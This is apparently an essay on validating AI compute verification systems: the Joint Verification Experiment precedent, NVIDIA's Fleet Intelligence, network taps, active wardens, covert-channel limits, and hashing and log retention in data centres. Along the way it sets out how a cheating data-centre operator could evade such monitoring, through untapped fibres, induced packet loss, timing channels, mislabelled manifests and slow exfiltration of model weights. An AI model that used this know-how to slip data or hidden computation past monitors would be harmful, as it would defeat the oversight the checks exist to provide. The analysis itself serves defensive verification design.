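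In the Joint Verification Experiment, the United States set off a nuclear explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and the Soviet Union set one off at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Each side measured the other's explosion both with a cable close to the blast and with seismometers. The two countries learned that the cable method could work at both sites, and they learned what it took to host a foreign crew near a weapon. Seismologists could also calibrate their formula against a Soviet explosion whose yield had been measured independently.

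The two governments drew on this experience when they negotiated a new verification protocol, which they signed in June 1990. It allowed measurements close to the explosion, seismic monitoring inside the testing country and on-site inspections. The US Senate approved the treaty that September, and it entered into force in December, sixteen years after it was signed.

The experiment is limited evidence for testing first. Two explosions are too few to establish an error rate, and neither host was trying to deceive the instruments. Relations between the two countries were also improving, which might have brought ratification anyway. Still, the experiment helped turn a long argument about measurement into a procedure both governments accepted. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm that is building a pilot system, proposes the experiment as one of the models for AI in its post *AI Verification is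 needed for the US & China* (2026).

### Deterrence by many imperfect checks

The covert adversary model, in which a party cheats only if it expects not to be caught, seems to make much of this testing unnecessary. Aumann and Lindell devised it for cryptographic protocols. A protocol in their model only has to guarantee some minimum probability of catching cheating, rather than make cheating impossible.

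Cankaya applies this idea to data centres. An openly hostile attacker can keep trying, but a covert one loses if it is caught once, so the verifier can combine many imperfect checks. Suppose each of the six layers that Baker and colleagues describe has a 20% chance of detecting a violation. If the layers are independent, they all miss it 26% of the time (0.8⁶) and at least one catches it 74% of the time. Similarly, if cheating takes 300 separate acts, each with a 1% chance of exposure, the chance of catching at least one is about 95%. A verifier who accepts these figures has no reason to prove that any single layer works.

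The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends on the probability of detection assumed for each layer. In Aumann and Lindell's setting, a mathematical proof establishes the minimum probability. Nobody has a comparable proof for a building full of cables, guards and software. The layers may also fail together, for instance if several depend on the same incomplete list of buildings. If their failures coincide completely, six layers that each have a 20% chance of detection still have only a 20% chance combined.

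Repeated violations are more likely to be caught only if each one carries a new risk of detection. A prover that has rehearsed may have found a method that the system always misses, in which case the three-hundredth use is as safe as the first. Cankaya replies that the prover would have to get past every layer at once, on every attempt. That makes evasion harder only to the extent that the layers have different weaknesses, which testers would have to establish.

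More layers also produce more false alarms. The verifier could reduce these by acting only when at least two layers raise an alarm instead of one, but in the example above this would cut the chance of detection from 74% to 34%. The parties can't choose sensibly between these rules without measured error rates for each layer.

The objection does lower the standard a system has to meet. Testers could aim to show that the whole system detects violations often enough to deter them, which is much easier than proving each layer sound.

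### Designs that need no shared trust

Another objection is that warhead monitors were so hard to validate because both sides had to trust the same electronics, and the newer designs remove that need. Each side continually checks the other's output, so the system is in effect tested every time it runs, and a long study beforehand might add little.

This is a good reason to spend less effort searching chips for sabotage, but it applies mainly to what a device sends and much less to what it fails to record. If some traffic leaves by a route that no tap covers, the two sets of hashes will still match. The design makes verification depend less on the electronics and more on the walls, the cable plan and the guards. The cross-checks also need work. When two processors that check each other disagree, something has to raise an alarm over a channel that can withstand a hostile state, and Cankaya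 lists the choice of channel as an open question.

Cross-checks also cannot detect information that leaks through legitimate messages. An essay in War on the Rocks, a website about security policy, warns that a series of aggregate reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Even narrow compliance results could reveal when a new model is due if they are combined with satellite images and information about hiring and power use. The monitored state also has to consider what better software might later infer from stored reports. The essay proposes that monitoring should be "filterable", meaning that the compliance result can be separated from everything else and the inspected party can check what the other side collected and kept. It adds that whether this is possible against a hostile state "remains conjecture". Testers could investigate these leaks by giving analysts several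 months of real verdicts and asking what they can infer.

### How much uncertainty to accept

A sceptic might accept all of this and still deny that tests can settle whether to rely on a system, because how much uncertainty a state will tolerate is a political choice. War on the Rocks gives the example of the early 1963 negotiations over a comprehensive nuclear test ban. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed on-site inspections. Khrushchev offered three a year, and Washington wanted seven. Both numbers reflected how much doubt each government would accept and how much spying it feared from inspectors, rather than a technical calculation. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

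On this view, a measured detection rate of 85% would restart the same argument. It might even help opponents of an agreement, who could always demand a higher rate.

Testers cannot decide how much risk a government should take, but better measurement can change how much assurance each political choice gives. Suppose seismometers recorded 100 unexplained events a year. Seven inspections would cover 7% of them, and three would cover 3%. If better seismology could explain all but 20, three inspections would cover 15% of the remainder. In this invented case, Khrushchev's three inspections would have given Washington more assurance than it had expected from its own seven.

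Opponents can also exploit an unmeasured error rate, perhaps more easily, since nobody can contradict them. The parties could make this harder by agreeing on acceptable error rates before they see the results. The testers would then report the rates and leave the decision to the governments.

### The cost of waiting

Political opportunities may not last long enough for a proper test programme. According to Amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. If governments took up such an idea after a serious accident, they might have only months to act. For this reason, Cankaya wants a system that can be deployed in weeks or months. An agreement with imperfect verification might then do more good than a validated system that arrives too late.

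Whether to wait depends on what a failure would cost. Suppose a working agreement is worth V to a state, and an undetected failure would take L off that value. If the untested system has a 30% chance of failing in this way, joining now is worth

V − 0.3L.

Now suppose a year of tests would reduce that chance to 10%, but there is a 20% risk that the opportunity disappears in the meantime. Waiting is worth

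0.8 × (V − 0.1L).

Waiting is better if L is more than about nine-tenths of V. A state should wait if being deceived might leave it permanently behind, and join now if it could recover quickly. The calculation excludes any harm that AI might do during the extra year, and that harm would be a reason to join sooner.

The objection is therefore correct in some circumstances. It is also a reason to begin testing before any negotiation starts, when a year's delay does much less harm. Baker and colleagues write that investment, pilots and red teaming will determine whether states eventually find "a few nascent options or many tried-and-tested technologies".

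Governments that have to act sooner could make a narrower agreement. The 1963 nuclear test ban covered only the kinds of test that governments could monitor without inspectors. An early AI agreement could likewise rely on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence, which Baker and colleagues think could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation.

### False confidence from a passed test

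Testing a system could also be more dangerous than leaving it untested and distrusted. A study might find that the system resisted a particular team for six weeks under particular conditions, but a minister may hear only that it was "independently verified". People who had distrusted the system would then relax, while a careful adversary would read the report to learn what the testers had not tried.

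This is a serious risk, and the history of security certificates suggests it is common. But suspicion tends to fade once equipment is in place and people need answers from it. The choice is then between relying on a system with known limits and one whose limits nobody has measured. Testers cannot stop a government from ignoring the conditions attached to a result, but they can make the result harder to misuse by stating the claim, the adversary and the conditions in the same sentence as the result, publishing failures, and specifying which changes to the system would invalidate it.

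Readers also need to check what an outside assessment covered. NVIDIA's *Security and Compliance* page describes a commitment to external validation, and the programmes it lists include an Indian customs scheme and an American cargo security scheme. These two schemes may be valuable, but they don't show whether a monitoring tool gives correct results when a customer wants to deceive it.

### The case of NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

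That question became practical on 30 November 2026, when NVIDIA announced that it would require non-US neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out AI computing, to use its monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence. The tool is supposed to let them verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export controls. NVIDIA said Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

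The tool is meant to show that a chip is genuine and in a permitted place, which is a much simpler claim than the one a network tap checks. It reveals little about which model the chip is running. According to a technical post NVIDIA published in May 2026, the customer installs a program called an agent on each server. The agent collects measurements of the GPU's configuration, which the GPU signs with a certificate stored on the chip. NVIDIA's own attestation service compares the measurements with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. These checks run daily or on demand. They work on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the older Hopper generation, which the tool can monitor only in other ways.

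The post explains the integrity check in some detail, but not how the service would verify a chip's location. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported earlier that a planned feature would estimate location from the delay in communicating with servers run by NVIDIA. Light in glass fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. A slower reply is harder to interpret, because congestion also causes delay. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) noted that NVIDIA had not given a start date for the requirement or the exact method for checking location during audits.

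No independent test of Fleet Intelligence appears to have been published by early December 2026. NVIDIA mentioned none in its announcement, and news coverage of the requirement did not report one, although a study in a specialist venue could have gone unnoticed. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reported in 2025 that a location check based on delays had been demonstrated on NVIDIA's H100 chips, but that demonstration was of the general method and preceded Fleet Intelligence. NVIDIA has released the agent's source code, so outsiders can examine what it collects, but NVIDIA runs the service that produces the verdict.

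The missing test matters more because the tool's purpose has changed. When NVIDIA first described the software, it was an optional service for operators who wanted to spot overheating and failing parts. Those operators had every reason to install the agent properly and not tamper with it. Later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, cloud providers in the region had to enrol to become official NVIDIA partners. The tool may now have to expose an operator that is helping to smuggle chips, and its record with cooperative customers doesn't show whether it can.

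The security firm Lava disclosed a flaw in DCGM Exporter, another NVIDIA monitoring tool, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs*. The flaw scored 8.2 out of 10 on a standard severity scale and could interrupt monitoring. NVIDIA fixed it in a later version. This shows that outside scrutiny of NVIDIA's monitoring software can find flaws that NVIDIA then fixes, though Fleet Intelligence is a separate product and may not share this weakness.

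NVIDIA also has a commercial interest in the answers. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in November 2025 that the company had found no diversion of its chips to China. Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* describes how senators challenged him about this at a hearing in December 2026, where he maintained that his statements were truthful. Whether or not they were, a regulator can more easily defend a verdict that doesn't depend only on the company that sells the chips. Customers and foreign governments might benefit from an outside test too. TRT World reported that China's cybersecurity regulator had questioned NVIDIA about whether location features could serve as backdoors, which NVIDIA denies.

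The argument for testing first is weaker here in other ways. NVIDIA can correct an agent or a cloud service much more easily than a treaty partner could replace taps. NVIDIA also says it will keep visiting customers' sites after delivery, so the tool need not be the only evidence. An honest company might lose some business over a false alarm, but it could ask for an inspection.

It seems reasonable, then, for NVIDIA to require the tool before an independent test, provided that officials use its results to decide where to investigate. To treat a pass as proof that a chip has not moved, they would need evidence of how well the tool detects diversion, which NVIDIA has not published. The number of chips covered does not provide that evidence, as TecnoAndroid also observed, because it measures only how widely customers have installed the tool.

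### Reliance that grows with evidence

The same approach could work for AI compute verification in general. Governments and companies would start using a system before it was fully validated, but limit what depended on it, and rely on it more as the evidence improved. Amodo describes the field as moving step by step towards more robust and precise verification.

At first, a mismatch would only lead the verifier to question the prover, and no state would limit its own AI because of a clean result. The reciprocal warning agreement discussed in War on the Rocks could suit this stage. Under it, the United States and China would declare training runs above a certain size and allow them to be monitored, but would not accept a cap on what they could build. If the monitoring failed, a state could be taken by surprise, but it would not have given up its own development.

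The parties could also begin storing hashes during the trial period. Once testers had validated the auditing software, the verifier could use it to check those records.

Reliance could then grow with what the tests had shown. If testers secretly planted 30 violations and the system caught all of them, the result would support a detection rate of at least 90% for violations of that kind, with 95% confidence. A cautious government would plan for a 90% detection rate and would also want to know whether the planted violations resembled those a determined state would attempt.

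The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests is a precedent for both the benefits and the drawbacks of this approach. The provisional arrangement lasted until ratification, but it left the two countries with years of accusations that the available measurements could not resolve.

Reducing reliance on a verification system may be harder than extending it. A state that has restrained its AI development cannot recover the lost time if testers later find a serious fault, and officials who have defended the system will be reluctant to say they trust it less. The parties could decide in advance which events would suspend reliance, such as a major software change or a successful attack by testers, and what each side could do until new tests were complete. They would also need to state what evidence justified each increase in reliance.

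## Testing the network taps

The verifier's later checks all depend on the tap's record, so the tap must record everything that crosses the boundary of the monitored computers. It must also send the verifier nothing except the agreed hashes. The prover, meanwhile, needs its network to keep working. Cankaya estimates that a unit of 256 GPUs could earn about $100,000 a day from inference. That income would stop if a tap on the unit's only outside connection failed.

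### What testers would measure

These requirements can be turned into quantities that testers could measure:

| Quantity | What testers would measure | Who suffers from a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Missed packets | Packets that got through but do not appear in the tap's record, at full line rate (the link's maximum speed) | Verifier |
| Signal loss | Light that the tap takes from the cable | Prover |
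| Added delay | Time between a packet entering the tap and leaving it | Prover |
| Behaviour during faults | Traffic that passes, or stops, while part of the tap is broken | Both |
| Untapped links | Paths across the boundary that have no tap | Verifier |
| Extra output | Information that reaches the verifier beyond the agreed hashes, in bits per second | Prover |

Even a tiny loss rate matters on a fast link. If a tap misses one packet in a million on a full 100-gigabit link, it fails to record about 100 kilobits a second, or roughly a gigabyte a day. Random losses would be of little use to a cheating prover, who couldn't choose which packets the tap missed. It would be much more serious if the prover could cause losses on purpose.

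Missed packets also cause false alarms. Suppose the tap computes one hash for every 100 packets. A single missing packet makes the hash wrong, so a loss rate of one in a million spoils about one hash in 10,000. A verifier that challenged 3,000 hashes would have a 26% chance of finding at least one mismatch, even if the prover was honest. The prover would notice the fault when it recomputed the hashes from its own records, but the parties would have to agree beforehand on how the prover should report it.

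Signal loss matters for *passive taps*, which use a splitter to divert some of the light in a fibre. Engineers measure it in decibels. If a fraction f of the light stays on the original cable, the loss is

L = −10 log₁₀ f.

Splitting the light evenly weakens the signal by 3 decibels. A 95:5 split weakens it by only 0.2 decibels, plus up to about 0.3 for imperfections and joints, but gives the tap only a twentieth of the light. Engineers can measure these losses with simple equipment. The Fiber Optic Association's *Testing Fiber Optic Couplers, Splitters Or Other Passive Devices* describes putting a light source on the input and a power meter on each output in turn, then reversing the direction.

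Corning, which makes optical fibre, considers a 50:50 split acceptable for most Ethernet links, but Cankaya prefers 95:5 where possible for the fast links inside AI data centres. Some links measured in Meta's data centres already run on weak signals, and Cankaya expects even half a decibel of extra loss to raise the failure rate measurably across a large site. Testers should therefore measure the weakest installed links as well as a new link on a bench.

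An *active tap* receives each packet and sends it out again. It restores the signal but adds delay, and it can change the packet.

### The Secure Gateway Device

The Secure Gateway Device, the edge device that Cankaya and colleagues propose, is an active tap. Its hashes cover only the packets' contents, so it also has to deal with anything hidden in the headers or the timing.

Computer scientists have discussed the *active warden* since the 1980s. It overwrites the header fields that the sender could choose freely. These include the port number, which identifies the program at each end of a connection, and the number from which the two machines start counting the data they exchange. The warden must store each replacement for as long as the connection lasts so that it can translate the replies back. This takes about 200 bytes of memory per connection.

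The replacement values are jointly generated random numbers, because fixed values would be easy to check but also predictable, which would let outsiders hijack connections. The device prepares the numbers in bulk, so no packet has to wait for one, and uses them in strict order. Both parties therefore know which value should appear in each field and can easily test the warden by counting mismatches.

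The warden then holds the packets in a buffer and releases them on a fixed schedule, which removes most of the information that the gaps between them could carry. Cankaya and colleagues use a 10-millisecond buffer as an example. A language model typically takes 10 to 100 milliseconds to produce each token, so a person reading the answer would hardly notice the delay. The whole answer arrives slightly later, but the delay doesn't build up from token to token. A program that makes hundreds of short requests one after another would be delayed on every request, so testers should measure that case separately.

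The verifier relies on the *hash processor* to compute the hashes. The hashes reach the verifier through the prover's re-timing equipment, and splitters on either side of that equipment let each party check the other.

The device's position affects what it can read. In the research note, Cankaya expects that traffic at the edge of the building will often be unencrypted already. In the later paper, Cankaya and colleagues describe traffic that arrives encrypted and is decrypted at a gateway, and they put the device just behind that gateway. If the traffic is still encrypted at the tap, the device hashes the encrypted version and the prover has to store the keys. Operators probably differ in how they handle this, so testers would have to establish which case applies at each site.

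At a large site, the Secure Gateway Device would probably be spread over many software processors, perhaps one per pod. Cankaya and colleagues expect engineers to divide the warden's work this way because a central device would need too much memory to track every connection. Using software processors would conflict with Cankaya's preference for taps that nobody can reprogram, and a test of a fixed-circuit prototype would not cover the software version.

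### What engineers have shown so far

Most of the parts exist separately. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2020 system by Xing, Kang and Chen that ran a warden on a programmable network switch at 100 gigabits a second and tracked 200,000 connections at once. That warden had one owner, who trusted it, so nobody had to show a rival that it was working properly.

The team's simulation ran at about 39 megabits a second, some 2,500 times slower than a 100-gigabit link. It was written in Python, which is slow for this kind of work, so the result is weak evidence of how fast a finished device would be. The team argues that software can be fast enough, citing Google's network, where one ordinary server processes 37 gigabits a second. It also says the complete setup still needs to be tested empirically.

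Commercial taps, such as those at Deutsche Börse, provide better evidence about speed, but not about how taps would perform under a hostile operator. Cankaya lists network cards that can capture two 200-gigabit streams without loss.

The most detailed public measurements come from Amodo's *Network Traffic Hashing*, which describes attempts to hash a 400-gigabit link with off-the-shelf equipment. The tests cover the hashing done behind a tap. Amodo mentions earlier work on the taps themselves and plans to publish more about it.

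The engineers first tested the hash functions on data already in a 32-core server's memory. The fastest, a version of SipHash, exceeded 400 gigabits a second at every packet size. They then sent the server real packets from a second machine through a network card. SipHash and one other function kept up with packets of 1,500 bytes or more, but no function kept up with packets of 64, 128 or 512 bytes, and the server lost packets. Using more than 32 workers worsened performance with small packets because the workers had to share processor cores.

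Both fast functions require a secret key. BLAKE3, which doesn't need one, kept up only with packets of 9,000 bytes. A specialised NVIDIA network processor levelled off at about 162 gigabits a second because each packet had to cross its memory twice.

Benchmarks of the hashing alone would not have revealed the problem with small packets, because the server could hash them fast enough but couldn't receive and hash them at the same time. This matters for chatbots if, as Cankaya and colleagues assume, their replies leave in packets of about 200 bytes. A single pod sends less than a gigabit a second, which a server like Amodo's could probably handle easily. A device that combined the traffic of hundreds of pods might need circuits designed for hashing, which Amodo intends to try next.

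Amodo is building a pilot that combines taps and recomputation on a rack of NVIDIA H200 GPUs. The pilot could provide measurements of a tap working as part of a larger system.

### Testing a tap in the laboratory

Cankaya and colleagues suggest a first test with a single inference server, a prototype of their device and a verification server, which would not need a data centre. They expect the hardware to cost less than the staff time.

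1. **Send known traffic.** One machine sends numbered packets through the tap to another, and both machines keep a list. The testers compare these lists with the tap's record. If a packet arrived but isn't in the record, the tap missed it. If the sender's list has a packet that never arrived, the tap or the network dropped it. During the test, the tap should log every packet individually, because a wrong hash for a group of 100 doesn't show which packet caused the problem.
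2. **Increase the load.** The testers repeat the comparison at full line rate with small packets, large packets and sudden bursts. They should also send a few very large streams. Amodo had to vary the addresses in its test traffic so that the work would spread across the processor's cores, and it isn't yet clear whether real data-centre traffic would spread so conveniently.
3. **Break parts of the tap.** The testers cut power to the hash processor, unplug the fibre to the verifier and restart the warden while connections are open. Each time they record how much traffic passed without a hash, how much service the customers lost, and how long both parties took to notice.
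4. **Let each side inspect the device and sabotage it.** The prover and the verifier each dismantle copies chosen at random. Each then plants a fault in a component that the other is supposed to monitor. For example, the verifier's engineers might install a hash processor that adds one extra bit to one message in a million. The prover should detect it, since it recomputes every hash, but the test would show whether the alarm works and whether anyone responds.

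A full 100-gigabit link carries about 225 billion 200-byte packets an hour. If the tap missed none of them, the testers could be 95% confident that its random loss rate under those conditions was below about 1.3 in 100 billion. But packet losses usually come in clusters when a buffer fills or a part fails, so the testers may learn less from an hour of steady traffic than from a few minutes of bursts and faults.

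The fault tests would also require the parties to decide whether a tap should block traffic or let it through when the hash processor fails. Blocking all traffic protects the record but stops the prover's business. Letting traffic through for even one second on a 100-gigabit link leaves a gap of 12.5 gigabytes in the record, and would give a dishonest prover a reason to cause faults. A spare tap that takes over automatically would ease this tradeoff, provided testers measured how much traffic passes unrecorded during the changeover.

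### How much information can still get out

No tap can remove every hidden signal. Cankaya and colleagues think trying to block even single bits is probably futile, so the practical aim is to cap how much information can get out.

If a channel offers r opportunities a second, and a receiver can distinguish at most k possibilities each time, the channel can carry no more than

C = r log₂ k

bits per second. With a 10-millisecond buffer there are 100 opportunities a second. A full 100-gigabit link can carry up to 625,000 small packets in each, so the number of packets alone could convey about 19 bits each time, or 1,900 bits a second. The same method gives limits for other kinds of channel. The table uses the team's estimates and adds the time each channel would need to carry a one-terabyte model.

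| Channel | Estimated limit | Time to carry one terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| Number of packets in each time window, per 100-gigabit link | 1,900 bits a second | About 130 years |
| Faked equipment failures, 200,000 GPUs | About 1,000 bits a day | About 20 million years |
| Unexplained variation in model outputs, 200,000 GPUs | About 40 megabits a second | Under three days |

The order in which packets from different connections leave could carry much more information than the number of packets. The team proposes fixing both, which would leave mainly the opening and closing of connections. Variation in model outputs is by far the largest channel, and no tap can close it, because the variation is in the contents that the tap accurately records. Limiting it depends on how precisely the verifier can replay the work.

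Cankaya estimates that a well-constrained edge might still let out about 100 bits of hidden data a second, or roughly a megabyte a day. At that rate a stolen model would take some 2,500 years to transmit, but a short result from a hidden computation could get out in seconds. The note calls for tests against real edge traffic and describes the leak rate as the most important unknown in deciding whether edge taps are enough on their own.

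Testers could check such estimates by putting a known signal into the equipment and measuring how much of it a receiver recovers on the other side. If the receiver recovers more than the calculated limit, the calculation is wrong. Recovering less doesn't prove that the limit holds, because a better receiver might recover more.

They would have to run the same test on the fibre to the verifier, where the prover is at risk. Even a perfect stream of hashes might reveal how busy the cluster is, because a busier cluster produces more of them. The parties could accept this leak or have the device send data at a constant rate, adding filler when traffic is light. Radio signals, power lines and heat bypass the tap, so they require shielding and separate measurements at the walls of the building.

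### Testing the installation

Tap installation needs its own test at every site, because even a tap that passes every laboratory test is useless if an untapped cable runs beside it. *Fides*, an open-source software test bed for verification taps, treats installation as a task that no software project can address.

The share of links with a tap is a misleading measure of coverage. Suppose 150 fibres of 400 gigabits a second leave a site and the technicians miss one. Coverage is 99.3%, but the untapped fibre can carry a one-terabyte model out of the building in 20 seconds. The verifier has to account for every fibre, because spot checks would probably miss the untapped one. An inspector who examined 30 of the 150 at random would have only a 20% chance of finding it.

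Testing the taps begins with a list of every cable that crosses the boundary, including spare fibres and the cables of the separate management network, which lets administrators control servers when the main network is down. Inspectors would trace each cable by hand and compare it with the building's plans. The prover may be reluctant to share those plans, which would leave the verifier in much the same position as the Norwegian inspectors at the British weapons site.

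Two practical tests could then check the list. In the first, the prover's staff send a numbered message to the outside from every network port on every server, and the verifier confirms that each message appears in a tap's record. Cankaya suggests placing more than one tap along a path, which would also reveal traffic that takes an unexpected route. In the second, the staff unplug every tapped cable, and the inspectors check whether any machine can still reach the outside. Unplugging the cables would interrupt the whole site, so the best time to do it is before the data centre opens.

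The result remains valid only until someone changes the cabling. Large data centres replace parts constantly, so the parties would need a rule for which repairs require a new inspection. During a test programme, the testers could make unannounced changes, such as installing an extra fibre, and measure how long the guards and inspectors take to find them.

### The harder links inside the data centre

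All of this is harder for taps on the links between chips. A 256-GPU unit of the kind Cankaya analyses sends less than a gigabit a second to the outside world, while its links to other units can carry about 205,000 gigabits a second. No tap could store all of that. Buffers that re-time the packets would slow the computation too much, so the taps would probably be passive splitters, which makes signal loss a much greater concern.

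Cankaya proposes putting a splitter on every fibre between units and using an optical switch to connect one fibre at a time, chosen at random, to a recording device. This might capture 0.01% of the traffic. If a hidden training run sent 30,000 separate blocks of data over these links, the device would have a 95% chance of capturing at least one, provided that the prover couldn't predict which fibre would be recorded. Testers would therefore have to check whether the switch gives every fibre its proper share of recording time and whether anything on the live cable reveals which fibre is being recorded.

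Storage links are easier because the tap could hash all their traffic, but that traffic comes in bursts. Cankaya cites figures from the AI company DeepSeek that put the peak at about 40 gigabytes a second and the average at about 3. Several units could share one set of hash processors to save money, but this would fail if all the units peaked at once, and a test at average load would not reveal that failure.

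Some internal links can't use ordinary splitters. Google's pods send light in both directions through the same fibre, which leaves little signal to spare. Tapping copper cables would require modified switches or signal boosters, and Cankaya expects at least a year of preparation before anyone could manufacture them. These links matter for some of the claims that verifiers would like to check. One such claim, in MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, is that no unreported training takes place even within a single rack. Traffic inside a rack may never reach a tap placed further out.

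The parties could also limit the speed of internal links instead of recording what crosses them. Training on many chips usually requires far more communication between them than inference does, so a low enough limit could make large training runs impractical while customers continued to get answers. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments on AI accelerators in which such limits distinguished training from inference, and Amodo has built a prototype limiter for server trays. A limiter is easier to test than a tap because testers only have to show that it never lets through more than the agreed rate, though they would still have to find every cable.

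## Testing the hashes and the logs

Even a tap that captures all traffic gives the verifier only a list of hashes. To learn anything from them, the verifier also needs the prover's stored traffic and the manifest that explains it. Cryptographers have studied hash functions for decades, so testers will probably find most faults in the record-keeping rather than in the hash functions.

### What a matching hash proves

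Suppose the tap records some data x and sends the verifier the hash H(x). Months later, the verifier challenges that hash and the prover produces data y. If H(y) = H(x), and nobody has broken the hash function, the verifier can conclude only that y is identical to x and that the data existed by the time the hash arrived.

A matching hash doesn't show that the manifest is true. Suppose a chatbot replies, "The tenant may leave with two months' notice." The manifest attributes the reply to Model A, which is on the approved list, but it came from Model B, which isn't. When the verifier challenges the hash, the prover hands over the exact sentence that the tap recorded. The hash matches because it depends only on the bytes, not on which model wrote them. To expose the false label, the verifier has to run Model A on the customer's request and see whether it produces that reply.

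Other errors call for different checks:

| What is wrong | Does the hash match? | What would reveal the error |
|---|---|---|
| The manifest names the wrong model | Yes | Replaying the request |
| The manifest labels a file of model weights as a backup of server logs | Yes | Reassembling the file and examining it |
| A manifest entry starts one hash too late | Yes | Reassembling the file, which lacks its beginning |
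| The data left through a cable with no tap | There is no hash to match | Inspecting the cables |
| One byte of the stored copy has changed | No | The comparison itself |

Testers can measure how well the auditing software catches false labels by giving it a manifest with, say, 50 planted errors among 1,000 entries. The errors should include ordinary mistakes as well as lies, since an honest prover will also mislabel some entries. Encrypted files need a separate test because their contents look random however they are labeled, so the software can check them only if the prover has kept the keys.

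The prover should also hash its private manifest and send the hash to the verifier soon after the work is done. Otherwise, the prover could rewrite an entry after learning which records the verifier had picked.

### How many packets each hash should cover

Cankaya lists the number of packets per hash as an open question, and Cankaya and colleagues describe the two extremes. If every packet has its own hash, the verifier has the most hashes to store, but each challenge requires little recomputation. If one hash covers a month's traffic, the verifier stores almost nothing, but a single challenge requires recomputing the whole month.

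They also work through an example with 150 packets per hash and one token per packet. Two replies are 120 and 70 tokens long. The first hash covers all of the first reply and 30 tokens of the second, and the next hash begins with the remaining 40. The prover keeps a lookup table to identify which replies to bring when the verifier challenges either hash.

If the prover's record lacks one packet, every later boundary in its table will be off by one, and no later hash will match unless the two sides can realign their groups. If they can, the lost packet spoils only one hash. A study should check how quickly they realign.

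In the example, the replies leave one after the other, but a real pod serves many customers at once. Cankaya's pod of 256 GPUs would send 100 single-token packets in about a quarter of a millisecond, far less than the time between one customer's tokens. Nearly all of the 100 packets would therefore go to different customers, and to check one hash, the auditing environment might have to process 100 conversations to check one token from each. The warden already tracks connections, so the tap could perhaps group packets by connection instead, though this would complicate its logic. Testers could try both methods and count the replays each challenge requires.

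Groups can also be too small to protect the prover's privacy, because a verifier could guess a few words of ordinary text by hashing each guess and checking for a match. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a determined verifier could work out texts of fewer than about seven tokens within a month. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each packet or covering about 100 packets with each hash. Reply formats that contain unpredictable details, such as the exact time, make guessing harder, but a prover might remove those details to save storage.

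### Order, time and missing hashes

The same packets in a different order give a different hash. This is a problem when a tap combines traffic from several fibres, because the tap and the prover's equipment may record two nearly simultaneous packets in opposite orders. The prover can reproduce the order later if the warden releases packets in a fixed order, which Cankaya and colleagues propose as a way to limit hidden signals.

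Each party times the hashes by its own clock, and a clock that runs fast by ten parts in a million gains almost a second a day. At 100 packets per hash, the pod described above would produce about 3,850 hashes a second, so a manifest entry that relied on that clock would soon point to the wrong records. Numbering the hashes is safer. Cankaya's sample manifest entries use times in one place and numbers in another, and a final design would have to settle which to use. The verifier would still need approximate times to work out whether the hardware had spare capacity for undeclared work.

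Numbering the hashes also lets the verifier detect gaps. If hashes 5,001 and 5,003 arrive, the verifier knows that 5,002 is missing. If nothing arrives, the verifier cannot tell whether the fibre has been cut or there is no traffic, unless the tap sends filler at a constant rate.

A *hash chain* gives stronger protection. For each new hash hₙ, the tap also computes

cₙ = H(cₙ₋₁ ‖ hₙ),

where ‖ means joining two strings. If anyone removes, changes or reorders an earlier hash, every later value of c comes out differently. The prover can recompute the chain, so it gives the tap no new way to leak information.

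A *Merkle tree* makes individual records easier to check. A computer hashes the records in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash, the root, remains. To show that a record belongs to the tree, the prover supplies one neighbouring hash for each level. If each hash covers 100 packets, a data centre with 100,000 GPUs might produce 63 trillion hashes a year. A tree of that size has 46 levels, so the proof for any record would be about 1.5 kilobytes.

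Cankaya suggests that taps could sign the roots of Merkle mountain ranges, which are sets of Merkle trees that can grow without being rebuilt. The signed roots would protect the verifier if the prover dropped hashes being sent out of the building.

### Keeping the plaintext

Cankaya and colleagues estimate the storage needed for a cluster of 100,000 NVIDIA Hopper GPUs. They assume that each GPU produces 2,000 tokens a second and that every token leaves in its own packet, inside a 200-byte wrapper, with its own 32-byte hash. Over a year, the verifier would collect about 200 petabytes of hashes (a petabyte is a thousand terabytes), and the prover would have to keep about 1,260 petabytes of plaintext. The plaintext would fill 45,000 hard drives of 28 terabytes each. At €500 a drive, that would cost €22.5 million, which Cankaya and colleagues estimate is under 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

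They call this a pessimistic upper bound, which is true for chat replies. With 100 packets per hash, the verifier's share would fall to 2 petabytes. But the estimate excludes backups, file transfers, and the servers and electricity that the drives need, and it includes the cost of only one copy of the data. A prover would be unwise to keep only one copy. If 1% of the drives failed, a verifier that challenged 3,000 random records would find about 30 missing, and an honest prover would fail those challenges.

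The prover could save space by storing only the tokens and rebuilding the wrappers when needed. A token's number fits in three bytes, so a year's tokens would take about 19 petabytes. But the rebuilt reply would have to be identical to the original, including any reference numbers and times in the wrapper, and if a software update changed a single space, no rebuilt reply would match. Rebuilding the packets is harder. According to Cankaya, ordinary operating systems divide the same data into packets differently from one run to the next, so the prover would need special networking software. Testers could archive a week of traffic, install several months of routine updates, and then ask the prover for the exact bytes.

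The parties would also have to agree on how long the prover keeps the plaintext data. Once the prover deletes it, nobody can check it against the hash or use newer auditing software to find what older software missed.

### How laboratories test hash functions

Governments already test hash functions for their own purchases. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Canadian government set up a testing programme in 1995, which NIST's *Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program* describes. A manufacturer tells NIST's server what its product supports, such as the message lengths it can hash. The server generates suitable inputs, the manufacturer runs them through the product, and the server compares the outputs with the correct answers. Anyone can practise on a demonstration server for free, but only accredited laboratories can run the tests that count towards a certificate.

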